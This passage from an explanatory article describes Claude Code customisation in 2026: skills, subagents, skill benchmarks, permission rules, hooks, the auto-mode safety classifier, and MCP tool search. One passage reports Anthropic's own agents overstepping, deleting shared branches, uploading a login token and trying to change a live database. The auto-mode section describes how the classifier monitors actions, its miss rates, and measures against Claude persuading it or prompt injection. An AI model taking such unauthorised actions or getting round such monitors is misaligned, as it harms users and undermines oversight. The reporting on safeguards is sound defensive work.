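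The reception was mixed. In *Anthropic open-sources its internal code-simplifier agent*, Sawers collected complaints that the release was little more than a shared prompt and could hardly be called "open source". Some users noted that the text had been visible in Anthropic's plugin repository for months. Others objected to paying for tokens to write the code and then paying again to clean it up. In a popular Reddit comment, someone joked about a user who waits several minutes for a simplified program, finds that it no longer works, and then hits the usage limit. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, a company that sells tools for giving agents better information before they write code, so it unsurprisingly prefers preventing messy code to cleaning it up.

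The complaint about the shared prompt is accurate, but it would apply to nearly every subagent. The file's value depends on whether its instructions work better than "simplify this", and no published test seems to have compared them. The prompt is also easy to move to another format. SkillsMP's *Code Simplifier* is the same prompt rewritten as a skill, with a new header and small wording changes.

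The most useful report came from a LessWrong user who tried the agent a couple of times in January. It removed functions and variables that were used only once, tidied up if-else blocks, and eagerly deleted Claude's own obvious comments, but it didn't attempt any higher-level changes. The user found it mildly useful but expected that a smaller, faster model could do the same job in a tenth of the time. They were replying to a programmer who found Claude's code correct but badly organised, and who typically rewrote it at half the length. An agent told to look only at recent changes is unlikely to do that kind of rewrite, because the new code may duplicate code in a file nobody has touched for a year.

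Anthropic's page for the plugin showed 346,763 installs on 2 December 2026, but the count doesn't show how many people have run it or still do. Claude Code now also has a built-in `/simplify`, which one user in the May discussion valued for finding code that could be reused. Anthropic had merged it into `/code-review`. After that user objected, Cherny said he would make `/simplify` check only for quality again and leave bugs to `/code-review`.

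### Skills that users wrote

Users could have Claude write the files for them. Riley Brown, who makes videos about building software with AI, asked Claude Code to connect itself to Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Claude wrote a skill for this, and Brown shared it. Claude can't draw a photorealistic picture itself, but it can run a command that sends a description to Google's service and saves the resulting image. The skill records how to do this, so the user doesn't have to explain it again.

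Another user, who posts as elvis, built a similar skill in which Claude requests an image, looks at the result, revises the description and tries again. Later in the month, elvis combined it with an Anthropic plugin that let him mark the parts of an image he wanted to change. He found these visual notes more effective than words alone.

Skills can also call one another. When a user asked how to chain them, Cherny said users can ask Claude to run one and then the other, or to run them in parallel with subagents. If the combination works, the user can save that request as a skill too.

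Another kind of skill makes Claude interview the user. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained in January that coding models make wrong assumptions on the user's behalf and carry on without checking. In an interview, the user gives a one-line idea and tells Claude to ask questions about it before writing any code. Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool shows the user a question with a few suggested answers and returns the choice to the model.

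Suppose the request is "Let customers export their reports." Claude might ask which file formats to support, whether every employee may export, and what should happen with a report too large to open in a spreadsheet. When it has no more questions, it writes the decisions into a file. The user can then start a new session with that file, so the context window isn't full of discarded options. A user who saves the routine as a skill can start it with `/interview`. Answering the questions takes ten minutes, which is too long for a small fix. In a larger feature, a wrong assumption is easier to correct before Claude has built on it. Anthropic recommends the technique for larger features but hasn't published a measurement of its effect.

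### How much a subagent should know

Some users disliked how Claude worked with its subagents. One, deepfates, wrote in the winter that Opus 4.5 was worse at talking to subagents than one would expect from how well it talked to other models. The pseudonymous AI writer janus blamed the design, in which a main agent gives orders to subagents instead of collaborating with them as equals. According to janus, Opus 4.5 often failed to give its subagents enough context, partly because it found it disturbing to think honestly about what they were.

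That explanation is speculative, and there is a simpler one. An ordinary subagent receives only the main agent's handover, not the conversation. If the user has already ruled out two causes of a login failure but the handover is only "Find out why login fails", the subagent may spend its time investigating both. It usually returns a poor summary instead of asking for the missing details, as a colleague would.

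Janus preferred a messaging system that Opus 4.5 had built, in which full sessions exchange messages as peers. A message can interrupt the receiving session or wait for its next turn. Anthropic later added messaging between sessions, and subagents that Claude has named can now message each other. Since August 2026, Claude can also start a subagent that inherits the whole conversation, which Anthropic (2026) presents as a way to avoid explaining the background again. Anthropic also calls this a "fork", although `context: fork` in a skill gives the skill a separate context.

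A commenter in the May discussion argued that a reviewer with an empty context window is better placed to question an assumption such as "this must work like that", because it hasn't spent an hour building on it. Such a reviewer can also be cheaper, since each of its steps resends a short history instead of the main session's long one. The drawback is that the main agent receives only the verdict and may have to work out how a reported bug comes about. A fresh subagent therefore suits reviews of finished code, while one with the full conversation is better for continuing a half-finished investigation.

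### Whether skills improve results

Four benchmarks from 2026 gave agents the same tasks with and without skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, natural science and software. Human contributors supplied the skills from public repositories or their own experience. For three of the agents, the benchmark also had the model write its own skills before attempting the tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reused 84 of those tasks but also made the agents search 34,198 public skills for help.

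The other two studies looked only at programming. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills with ten tasks each. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 public web development skills on 50 projects. Neither study reports how many of its skills were written by people and how many by a model.

| Test | Source of the skills | Without skills | With skills |
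| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, average of 18 agent-and-model pairs | Human contributors | 33.9% | 50.5% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | Human contributors | 43.0% | 61.2% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | The model itself | 43.0% | 34.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Public collection, searched by the agent | 35.4% | 38.4% |
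| Han and colleagues, four agent-and-model pairs | Public | 76.6% of checks passed | 76.9% |
| Yang and Fan, four models | Public | Baseline | Down 1.3 to 4.2 points |

The human-supplied skills in the first two rows made a large difference and improved results for all 18 pairs. In one task, the agent had to identify flood risks from river measurements. Without a skill, agents tried their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's method and the function calls needed to apply it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The gain in software engineering was smaller, at 11.6 points, probably because the models' training already covers more of it.

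These figures are close to a best case because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of those they rated. Their reviewers checked that skills didn't contain the answers, but Liu and colleagues argue that some nearly do. For a related flood task, three skills together gave the data source, the address of the warning thresholds and code for counting the flooded days.

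Liu and colleagues then removed these advantages one at a time. When they told Claude to load the skills made for each task, it passed 55.4% of the time. When Claude could decide for itself, the pass rate fell to 51.2%, and Claude loaded all the skills in only 49% of attempts. Adding irrelevant skills to the list lowered the pass rate to 43.5%. When Claude had to search the whole collection, it passed 40.1% of the time if the collection included the skills made for the task and 38.4% if it didn't, which was only three points better than with no skills. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, agents usually found the right skill, and the remaining failures came later. A user who knows that a skill applies can type its name instead of relying on Claude to find it.

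Ordinary programming skills had an average effect close to zero. Han and colleagues loaded each skill by name so the agent couldn't overlook it, and found no significant effect for 92 of the 98. Four skills helped and two did harm. With 98 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results, so the count by itself is weak evidence of real effects. But two of the effects were large and in the same direction with every agent and model.

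The helpful one concerned Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. With the skill, all 40 attempts used the expected library. Without it, half used a custom replacement, which often failed, and the score was 17.7 points lower. The harmful one, a guide to running several operations at once in Python, lowered the score by 17 points. Another skill shows how such damage can happen. One task required four files in a folder called `ci`. The skill contained a template for almost exactly the right kind of file, but its first line named a different folder. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 copied the template, including the folder, and failed 14 of 16 checks. Without the skill, it had passed all 16.

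Yang and Fan tested whether length alone does harm by replacing each skill with an irrelevant one of about the same size. For Claude Sonnet 4, this accounted for 3.3 of the 4.2 points lost, which suggests that the extra text was a distraction regardless of its content. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the extra length had little effect, and the advice itself seemed to mislead the models. Their setup put the skill into every prompt, which raised token use by at least 72%. Claude Code loads a skill only when needed, so its users should see a smaller loss. Sonnet 4 was also an old model by January 2026.

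Several findings favour short skills that supply a missing step. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained 0.7. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that Jiang and colleagues found skills mainly guided procedure in 65.7% of cases and mainly supplied knowledge in only 4.5%. It also cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which more than 60% of the text in skills gave the agent nothing to act on.

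Agents scored lower with model-written skills than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Google's Gemini CLI. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, but the tasks and models have changed since, so the results aren't comparable.

Li and colleagues traced some of the failures. In 10 of 12 attempts they examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill that the model had written for it. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort that should have gone into the task. Other skills presented errors as fact. One listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agent that relied on it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. That example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the check to accept millimetres too.

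The test was also unusual in that the model had to write the skill before anyone had done the task, and was told not to solve it. Chen's Claudeception instead saves a method after Claude has found one that works, often with corrections from the user. Such a skill can include a detail that took an hour to discover, which a model writing in advance could only guess at.

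## Permission rules and hooks

CLAUDE.md files and skills affect only what the model tries to do. Permission rules and hooks let the user stop an action after the model has requested it. In January 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before every file edit and most terminal commands, so users who kept the defaults couldn't leave a large task unattended. Many of the settings users published were meant to reduce these prompts without putting their work at risk.

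### From request to decision

Suppose the model has changed the code of an online shop and requests `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Claude Code first runs any hooks that apply. If none of them blocks the command, it checks the permission rules in the user's settings files, which might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm install *)"],
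    "allow": ["Bash(npm *)"]
  }
}
```

Bash is the tool that runs terminal commands, and the asterisk stands for any text. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. `npm test` matches only the allow rule, so it runs immediately. `npm install` also matches the ask rule, so Claude Code asks the user. Claude Code refuses `git push`, even when it is chained to a permitted command.

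A narrow allow rule doesn't override a broader deny rule. In Anthropic's example, a user who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service can't make an exception for a harmless one that lists files, because deny rules always come first.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Commands that only read, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without asking the user. For most other commands, the default mode in January showed the command and waited for the user to approve it once, approve it and not be asked again about similar commands, or refuse. For a terminal command, "don't ask again" saves an allow rule that also applies to later sessions in the project. For file edits, the permission lasts only until the session ends.

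### Permission modes and plans

Claude Code now has six permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. The user can switch between most of them with Shift+Tab.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual (`default`) | Reading files, read-only commands | Claude Code asks |
| `acceptEdits` | Also edits and common file commands, including `rm`, in the working folder | Claude Code asks |
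| `plan` | Reading and exploring | Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan |
| `dontAsk` | Read-only actions and anything the user has allowed in advance | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Deny and ask rules still apply, and deleting a critical folder still needs approval |
| `auto`, added in March 2026 | Reading, edits in the project, and other actions that a second model lets through | Claude Code blocks the action and tells Claude why |

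In plan mode, Claude researches the task and writes a proposal before it edits anything. If a user asks for discount codes in the shop, Claude might read the checkout code and propose a new database table, a change to the function that calculates the total, and four tests. The user may notice that the plan applies the discount after tax when it should come before. Correcting this in the plan is easier than finding the mistake in finished code. The user can tell Claude what to change or press Ctrl+G to edit the plan directly.

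Approving the plan ends plan mode, and the user chooses whether to check each edit that follows. In January, as Mowshowitz noted, Claude Code began clearing the context window when the user approved a plan, so that the old research didn't take up room during the work. Anthropic has since made this optional.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with, since most commands are routine.

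The `dontAsk` mode suits unattended runs, but it also blocks the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions. *Stop asking me* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, warns that the agent can therefore leave work unfinished when it needs an answer.

### Three policies from January

Users who wanted fewer permission prompts had to decide which mistakes they would accept. Three policies from January 2026 range from cautious to almost unrestricted.

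| Policy | How often it interrupts | What an error could cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherny: pre-approve common commands known to be safe | Often at first, then when Claude needs something new | Little, if the commands really are safe |
| Petr Baudis: allow everything except `rm`, `git` and `curl` | Whenever Claude uses one of the three, which for `git` can be many times an hour | Whatever other commands can do, such as overwriting a file or emptying a database |
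| Skip all prompts | Almost never | Anything the user's account can reach, including passwords and live services |

Cherny said in his January thread that he normally left permission prompts on and used the `/permissions` menu to approve common commands in advance. It can be hard to judge which commands are safe. Even `npm test` runs whatever code is in the tests, which Claude may have just written.

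Such lists also tend to get looser. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written an allow rule for Bash. It said that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

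Baudis, a programmer, took the opposite approach, allowing shell commands by default and requiring approval for three: `rm`, which deletes files, `git`, which manages the project's history, and `curl`, which transfers data over the internet. In Claude Code, this policy takes one allow rule for `Bash` and three ask rules, which are checked first. Mowshowitz thought a version of this made sense for most uses, provided the system isn't actively trying to work around the rules, because most serious problems involve those three commands. He also expected a prompt for every `git` command to become annoying quickly. A user could narrow that rule to `git push` and a few commands that discard work. Rules that match the text of a command can't catch every harmful action, and Anthropic warns against treating them as a security boundary.

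The third policy uses the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which starts Claude Code in its bypass mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gives examples of the company's own agents taking too much initiative. One misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Each agent was trying to help, so an instruction to be helpful and careful might not have prevented these actions.

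The argument for the flag is that waiting for approval takes time every day, while disasters are rare. Mowshowitz wrote in January that withholding access slows Claude down a lot and that, for an individual, the balance of risk and reward was clear. He acknowledged the danger of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Another user, Anthony Morris, advised people to stop micromanaging and run the task again if Claude messed up. That works for a bad edit in a project with saved versions, but it won't undo a password leak. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

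### Isolated environments

Another way to avoid prompts is to run Claude Code where a mistake can do only limited damage. For very long tasks, Cherny used either `dontAsk` or the skip flag inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates the agent from the rest of the computer. Anthropic says to use bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers, which give programs their own set of files, or virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer.

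Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox for terminal commands. The operating system limits which files a command can change and which internet addresses it can contact, however the command is worded. Sandboxed commands can still delete the working folder, and by default Claude can retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permissions. A stricter setting turns off these retries.

Users complained about the extra work. Mowshowitz said a virtual machine would introduce "some frictions that many of us want to avoid". Anthropic called sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. If Claude has to install a package, test a website against a real payment service and upload the result, the user has to allow access for each step. Each exception also makes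 it possible for a mistake to affect something outside the sandbox. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, got tired of Claude taking over his screen to test programs, so he told it to set up its own virtual machine.

### How a hook works

Anthropic's guide *Claude Code power user customization* (December 2025) lists eight events that can trigger a hook's command. They include the start of a session, the moment before a tool runs (`PreToolUse`), the moment after it finishes (`PostToolUse`) and the end of Claude's reply, when a hook can check the work and have Claude keep working.

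The guide recommends a formatter as a first hook. Programmers use formatters such as Prettier to give code consistent spacing and line breaks. This version runs Prettier after every edit:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "jq -r .tool_input.file_path | xargs prettier --write"
      }]
    }]
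  }
}
```

After Claude edits `cart.js`, Claude Code compares the tool's name with the matcher. `Edit` matches, so Claude Code runs the command and passes it data that includes the file's path. The program `jq` extracts the path, and Prettier formats the file. This hook can't block the edit, which has already happened, but the user no longer has to remind Claude about formatting, and Claude doesn't have to take a separate step to do it.

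A hook that blocks dangerous commands has to run before they execute. In January, a user named Nick wished for a version of the skip flag that would skip every prompt "except rm". Daniel San replied that anyone using the flag should always install a hook called dangerous-command-blocker. It comes from claude-code-templates, a collection of ready-made add-ons, and can be installed with a single terminal command. The collection's *Security Components* page lists the hook among the essentials.

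A blocking hook of this kind works as follows:

1. The model requests `rm -rf uploads`, which deletes a folder and everything in it.
2. Claude Code finds a `PreToolUse` hook for the Bash tool and starts its script before running anything.
3. It passes the script the details of the request, including `"tool_name": "Bash"` and `"command": "rm -rf uploads"`.
4. The script compares the command with its list of dangerous patterns.
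5. If it finds a match, it prints an explanation and ends with exit code 2, a number that Claude Code treats as an order to block. Claude Code cancels the command and gives the model the explanation, so the model can try something else.
6. If it finds no match, it ends with code 0, and the request goes on to the permission rules.

The hook runs even with the skip flag on, which is why San recommended the combination. A hook can also approve the request, change it or have Claude Code ask the user, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

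Jeffrey Emanuel built a blocker similar to San's. He writes in *destructive_command_guard 0.5.4* that it began as a Python script, which he wrote because agents occasionally ran commands that destroyed hours of unsaved work. The blocker checks for dangerous `git` and file commands and now also supports Codex. In January, Mowshowitz was trying a mix of hooks and broad permissions instead of the skip flag, though he expected to work towards using the flag eventually. A hook runs with the user's permissions, so anyone installing a stranger's script should read it first.

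### A written rule compared with a hook

A line in CLAUDE.md against editing a project's password file is only a request, but a hook can enforce it. For a file named `.env`, Anthropic gives a script of about a dozen lines that runs before every edit and, if the file's path contains `.env`, exits with code 2 to block the edit.

The hook can still fail. If its matcher is written as `bash` instead of `Bash`, it never matches the tool, so the hook never starts. In the version Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Code treated exit codes other than 0 and 2 as non-blocking errors, so a script that crashed could let the action through. Hooks also had a default time limit of 60 seconds. A newer setting, `onFailure`, makes Claude Code block the action if the script can't start or takes too long. Users who depend on a hook can test it with a request it should block.

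Many written rules have no simple equivalent in the settings. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for security rules that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce without extra code. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a match, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A deny rule can enforce "Never run `npm publish`" but not "run `npm publish` only when cutting a release", because it can't check whether this is a release. It also can't enforce "never commit secrets", since permission rules don't inspect the contents of a commit.

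Yan left hooks out of the count because they need code. A hook that runs a password scanner before each commit would cover some of the remaining rules, but others call for judgement that a short script can't supply. The sample leaned towards small, recent projects, so the percentages may not apply to large companies, and the search missed about a third of the security rules in the files. Even so, a user who writes "never" in CLAUDE.md gets no sign of whether anything enforces it.

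### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, first as a preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a safer alternative to the skip flag for long tasks. A second AI model, called the classifier, makes most of the decisions that a user would otherwise make at the prompt.

Claude Code still applies the permission rules first. It then allows most reading and most edits inside the project. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including terminal commands and requests to websites. In the March design, the classifier first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If the answer was to block, it reviewed the action again, this time reasoning through it.

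The classifier judges a request using the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic left out Claude's explanations so that Claude couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also left out the contents of the files and web pages Claude has read, so that instructions hidden in them couldn't reach the classifier. A separate check scans incoming text for such instructions and warns Claude about them.

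By default, the classifier blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, overwriting shared history with a forced push, and deploying to a live service. It allows Claude to install packages that the project already lists. The defaults have changed since the launch. In March, the classifier blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but the current version normally allows them.

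The classifier also takes the user's messages into account. If the user says "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, but compaction can erase the message, so a deny rule is safer. Permission has to be specific, so "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

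Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions, March | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had wanted, March | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, March | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers, August | Missed 11%, while the testers missed 86.4% |
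| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, August | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

False alarms are rare enough to tolerate, at about one in 250 actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an ordinary user, because it comes from actions agents really attempted, but it is also the least precise. It is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize a forced push.

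In the August study, while each tester worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the common complaint that people stop reading the prompts. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer who was. In March, Anthropic said that auto mode was a big improvement on skipping permissions but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

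Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so some of the gap may come from differences in the users or their tasks. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, compared with 0.09% in bypass mode, so the models resisted nearly all such attempts even without auto mode.

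In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, while scripted runs started in Manual, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some of the January settings work differently in auto mode. Cherny's narrow rules still let familiar commands through without a review. Claude Code suspends Baudis's blanket permission, so the classifier reviews most of those commands, but his three ask rules still bring up a prompt. San's hook still runs. Users who have stayed with Opus 4.5 can't use auto mode because Anthropic doesn't support it on that model.

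## Outside tools, status displays and the limits of context

Besides controlling Claude's existing tools with permission rules and hooks, users in January 2026 were giving it new ones, mostly through MCP servers. The descriptions of those new tools could fill a third of the context window before the user typed anything. Long sessions filled the rest, and some of the month's most popular add-ons showed users how much room they had left.

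### How an MCP server offers tools

An MCP server can connect Claude Code to tools such as a database, an issue tracker or a web browser. It can run on the user's computer or on a company's servers. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* suggests adding one when users find themselves copying data from another tool into the chat.

When Claude Code connects to a server, it asks for a list of tools. The server replies with a definition of each one. A simplified definition from a server for GitHub might look like this:

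```json
{
  "name": "create_issue",
  "description": "Open a new issue in a repository.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "repo": { "type": "string" },
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "labels": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
    "required": ["repo", "title"]
  }
}
```

Suppose the user types, "File a bug about the broken checkout button." The model replies with a call to `create_issue` that gives the repository and a title. Claude Code checks its permission rules and passes the call to the server, which creates the issue on GitHub and returns a link. The link goes into the context window, like any other tool result.

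The model needs a tool's definition to fill in a call correctly, but until January Claude Code sent the definitions of every tool on every connected server with each request. MCP.Directory's *MCP context bloat* estimates that a well-documented tool takes 200 to 800 tokens. A user may have several servers, each of which may have dozens of tools.

### A third of the window

Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said in a January announcement, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that users had documented setups with seven or more servers taking over 67,000 tokens. MCP.Directory traces the figure to a GitHub report by one user, davidmoneil, on 10 November 2025. The definitions for his seven servers, including ones for GitHub, Docker and SSH, took 67,300 tokens.

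He measured against a context window of 200,000 tokens, which Anthropic's *Customize your status line* still gives as the default size. The definitions therefore took up 33.7% of the window. The GitHub server alone accounted for about 18,000 tokens, even in sessions that had nothing to do with GitHub.

That was only one person's setup, but Anthropic published similar numbers the same month. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives these approximate sizes for five servers:

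| Server | Tools | Tokens | Share of a 200,000-token window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 13% |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 10.5% |
| Sentry (error reports) | 5 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Grafana (monitoring charts) | 5 | 3,000 | 1.5% |
| Splunk (log search) | 2 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 27.5% |

The number of tools doesn't reliably indicate how much space they take up. Slack's 11 tools take up almost as much as GitHub's 35, because Slack's definitions are more than twice as long on average.

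Some reports gave even higher figures. CNCF's *Tool descriptions are eating up all your AI tokens* (2025), from a foundation that supports open-source software, describes a user with servers for GitHub, Grafana and Notion whose request for the ten latest issues in a repository used 102,000 tokens. That total is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures unless it includes definitions that the assistant sent more than once.

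The connected servers used 67,300 tokens, leaving davidmoneil 132,700 for everything else, so a conversation would reach compaction at least a third sooner than without them.

Long lists of tools also cause mistakes. According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic says the model gets worse at choosing tools once more than 30 to 50 are loaded.

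Users had found ways to shorten the lists. Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?* describes people editing a settings file to switch servers on and off as needed. Scott Spence, who maintains a search server, merged its 20 tools into 8 and reduced their size from 14,214 tokens to 5,663. GitHub added an option to load only some groups of its tools.

Simon Willison mostly avoided MCP. In an October 2025 post quoted by MCP.Directory, he argued that a command-line program could do almost anything he might want from an MCP server. The model can run such a program with `--help` to get its instructions, which take up no context until then. This works well for GitHub, which has a good command-line program, but not for services without one.

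### Tool search

Anthropic released a solution in Claude Code 2.1.7, and Shihipar announced it on 14 January. If the MCP definitions would take more than 10% of the context window, or 20,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window, Claude Code now held them back and gave the model a tool for searching them. The definitions in the seven-server setup came to more than three times this limit, though those from its GitHub server alone would have stayed just under it.

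If a user with tool search asks Claude to open a pull request, the model might search for "github". It gets back the definitions of matching tools, such as one for creating pull requests and one for listing issues, and calls the first. The definitions of other tools, such as Slack's, stay out of the context window. A search loads up to five tools by default, and they remain available on later turns.

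Anthropic had released the same technique in November for developers building their own agents. In its example, a setup with more than 50 MCP tools used about 77,000 tokens before any work began, and tool search cut this to 8,700. Anthropic describes the reduction as 85%, although those figures give 89%. Savings vary with the setup, and Spring AI's *Dynamic Tool Discovery with Tool Search Tool*, which documents a Java toolkit's own version of tool search, reports 34–64% across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

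In Anthropic's internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy also rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model had less room to improve because it was already more accurate.

Tool search adds a delay, because the model has to make one more round trip before it can use a tool. Anthropic says that loading every tool at the start is typically faster with fewer than about ten tools. The search can also miss a tool, because it compares the model's query with tool names and descriptions. For example, `search_slack_messages` turns up for more requests than `query_slack`. As a result, a badly described tool may never reach the model, though it would have before January.

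Willison was delighted, saying that context pollution was why he had rarely used MCP and that there was now no reason not to connect dozens or even hundreds of servers. Mowshowitz agreed that users could safely connect many servers, including ones they rarely needed.

Tool results take up space in the context window, separately from tool definitions. If Claude asks a database server for every order since June, the rows go into the window. Claude Code warns the user when a result exceeds 10,000 tokens and, by default, limits most results to 25,000, an eighth of a 200,000-token window. Shihipar said the team had experimented with letting Claude combine MCP tools through code, which can filter results before the model sees them, but had prioritized tool search.

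Each added server is also another program the user has to trust. Anthropic warns that servers that fetch outside content can expose users to prompt injection, and tool search does not reduce that risk.

Claude Code has since dropped the threshold and normally holds back all MCP tools. Users can restore January's 10% rule with a setting. In the million-token windows of newer models, the 67,300 tokens that filled a third of the window in November 2025 would take up only 6.7%, so that rule would load them all.

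Anthropic also applied tool search to Claude Code's own tools. *Claude Code defers most of its tool surface behind a search* (Kawamura, 2026) found in April that only a few, such as those for reading files and running commands, still loaded at the start. Rival products have followed. *MCP Tool Search Goes Default* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI's Codex had made tool search the default for MCP tools. GitHub now documents it for its Copilot command-line agent.

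### Compaction and how to avoid it

Tool search left more of the context window for the conversation, but a long session could still fill it and trigger compaction. The resulting summary could leave out details that still mattered.

Suppose a user and Claude spend an afternoon on a payment bug. They rule out the tax calculation and the currency conversion, and the user mentions that one old customer account must stay as it is. When Claude Code summarizes the conversation, it may keep only the fact that they are investigating the payment code. Claude might then test the tax calculation again or, worse, change the old account. Claude also has to search again for any MCP tools whose definitions were in the summarized messages. Rules in CLAUDE.md are safer because Claude Code doesn't rely on the summary to keep them.

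Daniel San, who had recommended the hook for blocking dangerous commands, turned off automatic compaction because of such losses and started a new session whenever one reached its limit. According to Mowshowitz, many people replied that anyone who hit automatic compaction had mismanaged their hooks, commands and subagents.

That reply is partly right, since subagents and hooks do keep material out of the main session. But some tasks are long anyway. In the payment example, the discarded theories are part of the work, and even if subagents did all the reading, the main session would still hold the conversation about what they found.

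Mowshowitz advised users to "rescue" important context into files when the window was nearly full. For the payment bug, the user could ask Claude to write down what they had ruled out, what they had decided and what remained to be done. After compaction, Claude can read the file to fill gaps in the summary. In San's approach, the file gives the new session context it would otherwise lack.

San's method lets the user choose what carries over, but someone has to be there to start the new session. Automatic compaction works better for a task running overnight, provided Claude has been saving notes along the way. All of this advice came from experience, and nobody in the argument seems to have compared the results of compacted and restarted sessions.

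To save notes in time, users need to know how full the context window is. In February, a developer complained in PhotoStructure's *Custom status lines for Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code didn't show this until it was arguably too late. He or she wanted the figure in view to know when to run a `/handoff` command. Another user's script, described in *Status Line*, turns orange at 86% and displays advice to finish the current task. At 96% it turns red and blinks.

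### Four add-ons

Both displays use Claude Code's status line, a strip at the bottom of the terminal that users can fill with the output of their own script. The most popular add-on for it was Claude HUD, which Mowshowitz listed in his first post along with others, including Claude Canvas, CallMe and Claude Code Docs.

The details below on the first three tools come from copies of their project pages in Ecosyste.ms' *Claude HUD* (2026), Ecosyste.ms' *Claude Canvas* (2026) and SourcePulse's *call-me*. Users could install all three as plugins from inside Claude Code.

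| Add-on | Author and start date | Requirements | GitHub stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude HUD | Jarrod Watts, 2 January 2026 | Claude Code 1.0.80 or later, and Node.js 18 or Bun (both run JavaScript programs) | 1,951 by 12 January |
| Claude Canvas | dvdsgl, 6 January 2026 | Bun, and tmux (which splits a terminal into panes) | 1,334 by 23 January |
| CallMe | ZeframLou, around the start of January 2026 | Accounts with a phone provider, OpenAI and ngrok | 2,594 by May |

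#### Claude HUD

HUD stands for "head-up display", the kind that shows pilots their instruments without making them look down. In January, its output in the terminal looked roughly like this:

```
[Opus] ███████░░░ 72% | shop git:(main) | 25m
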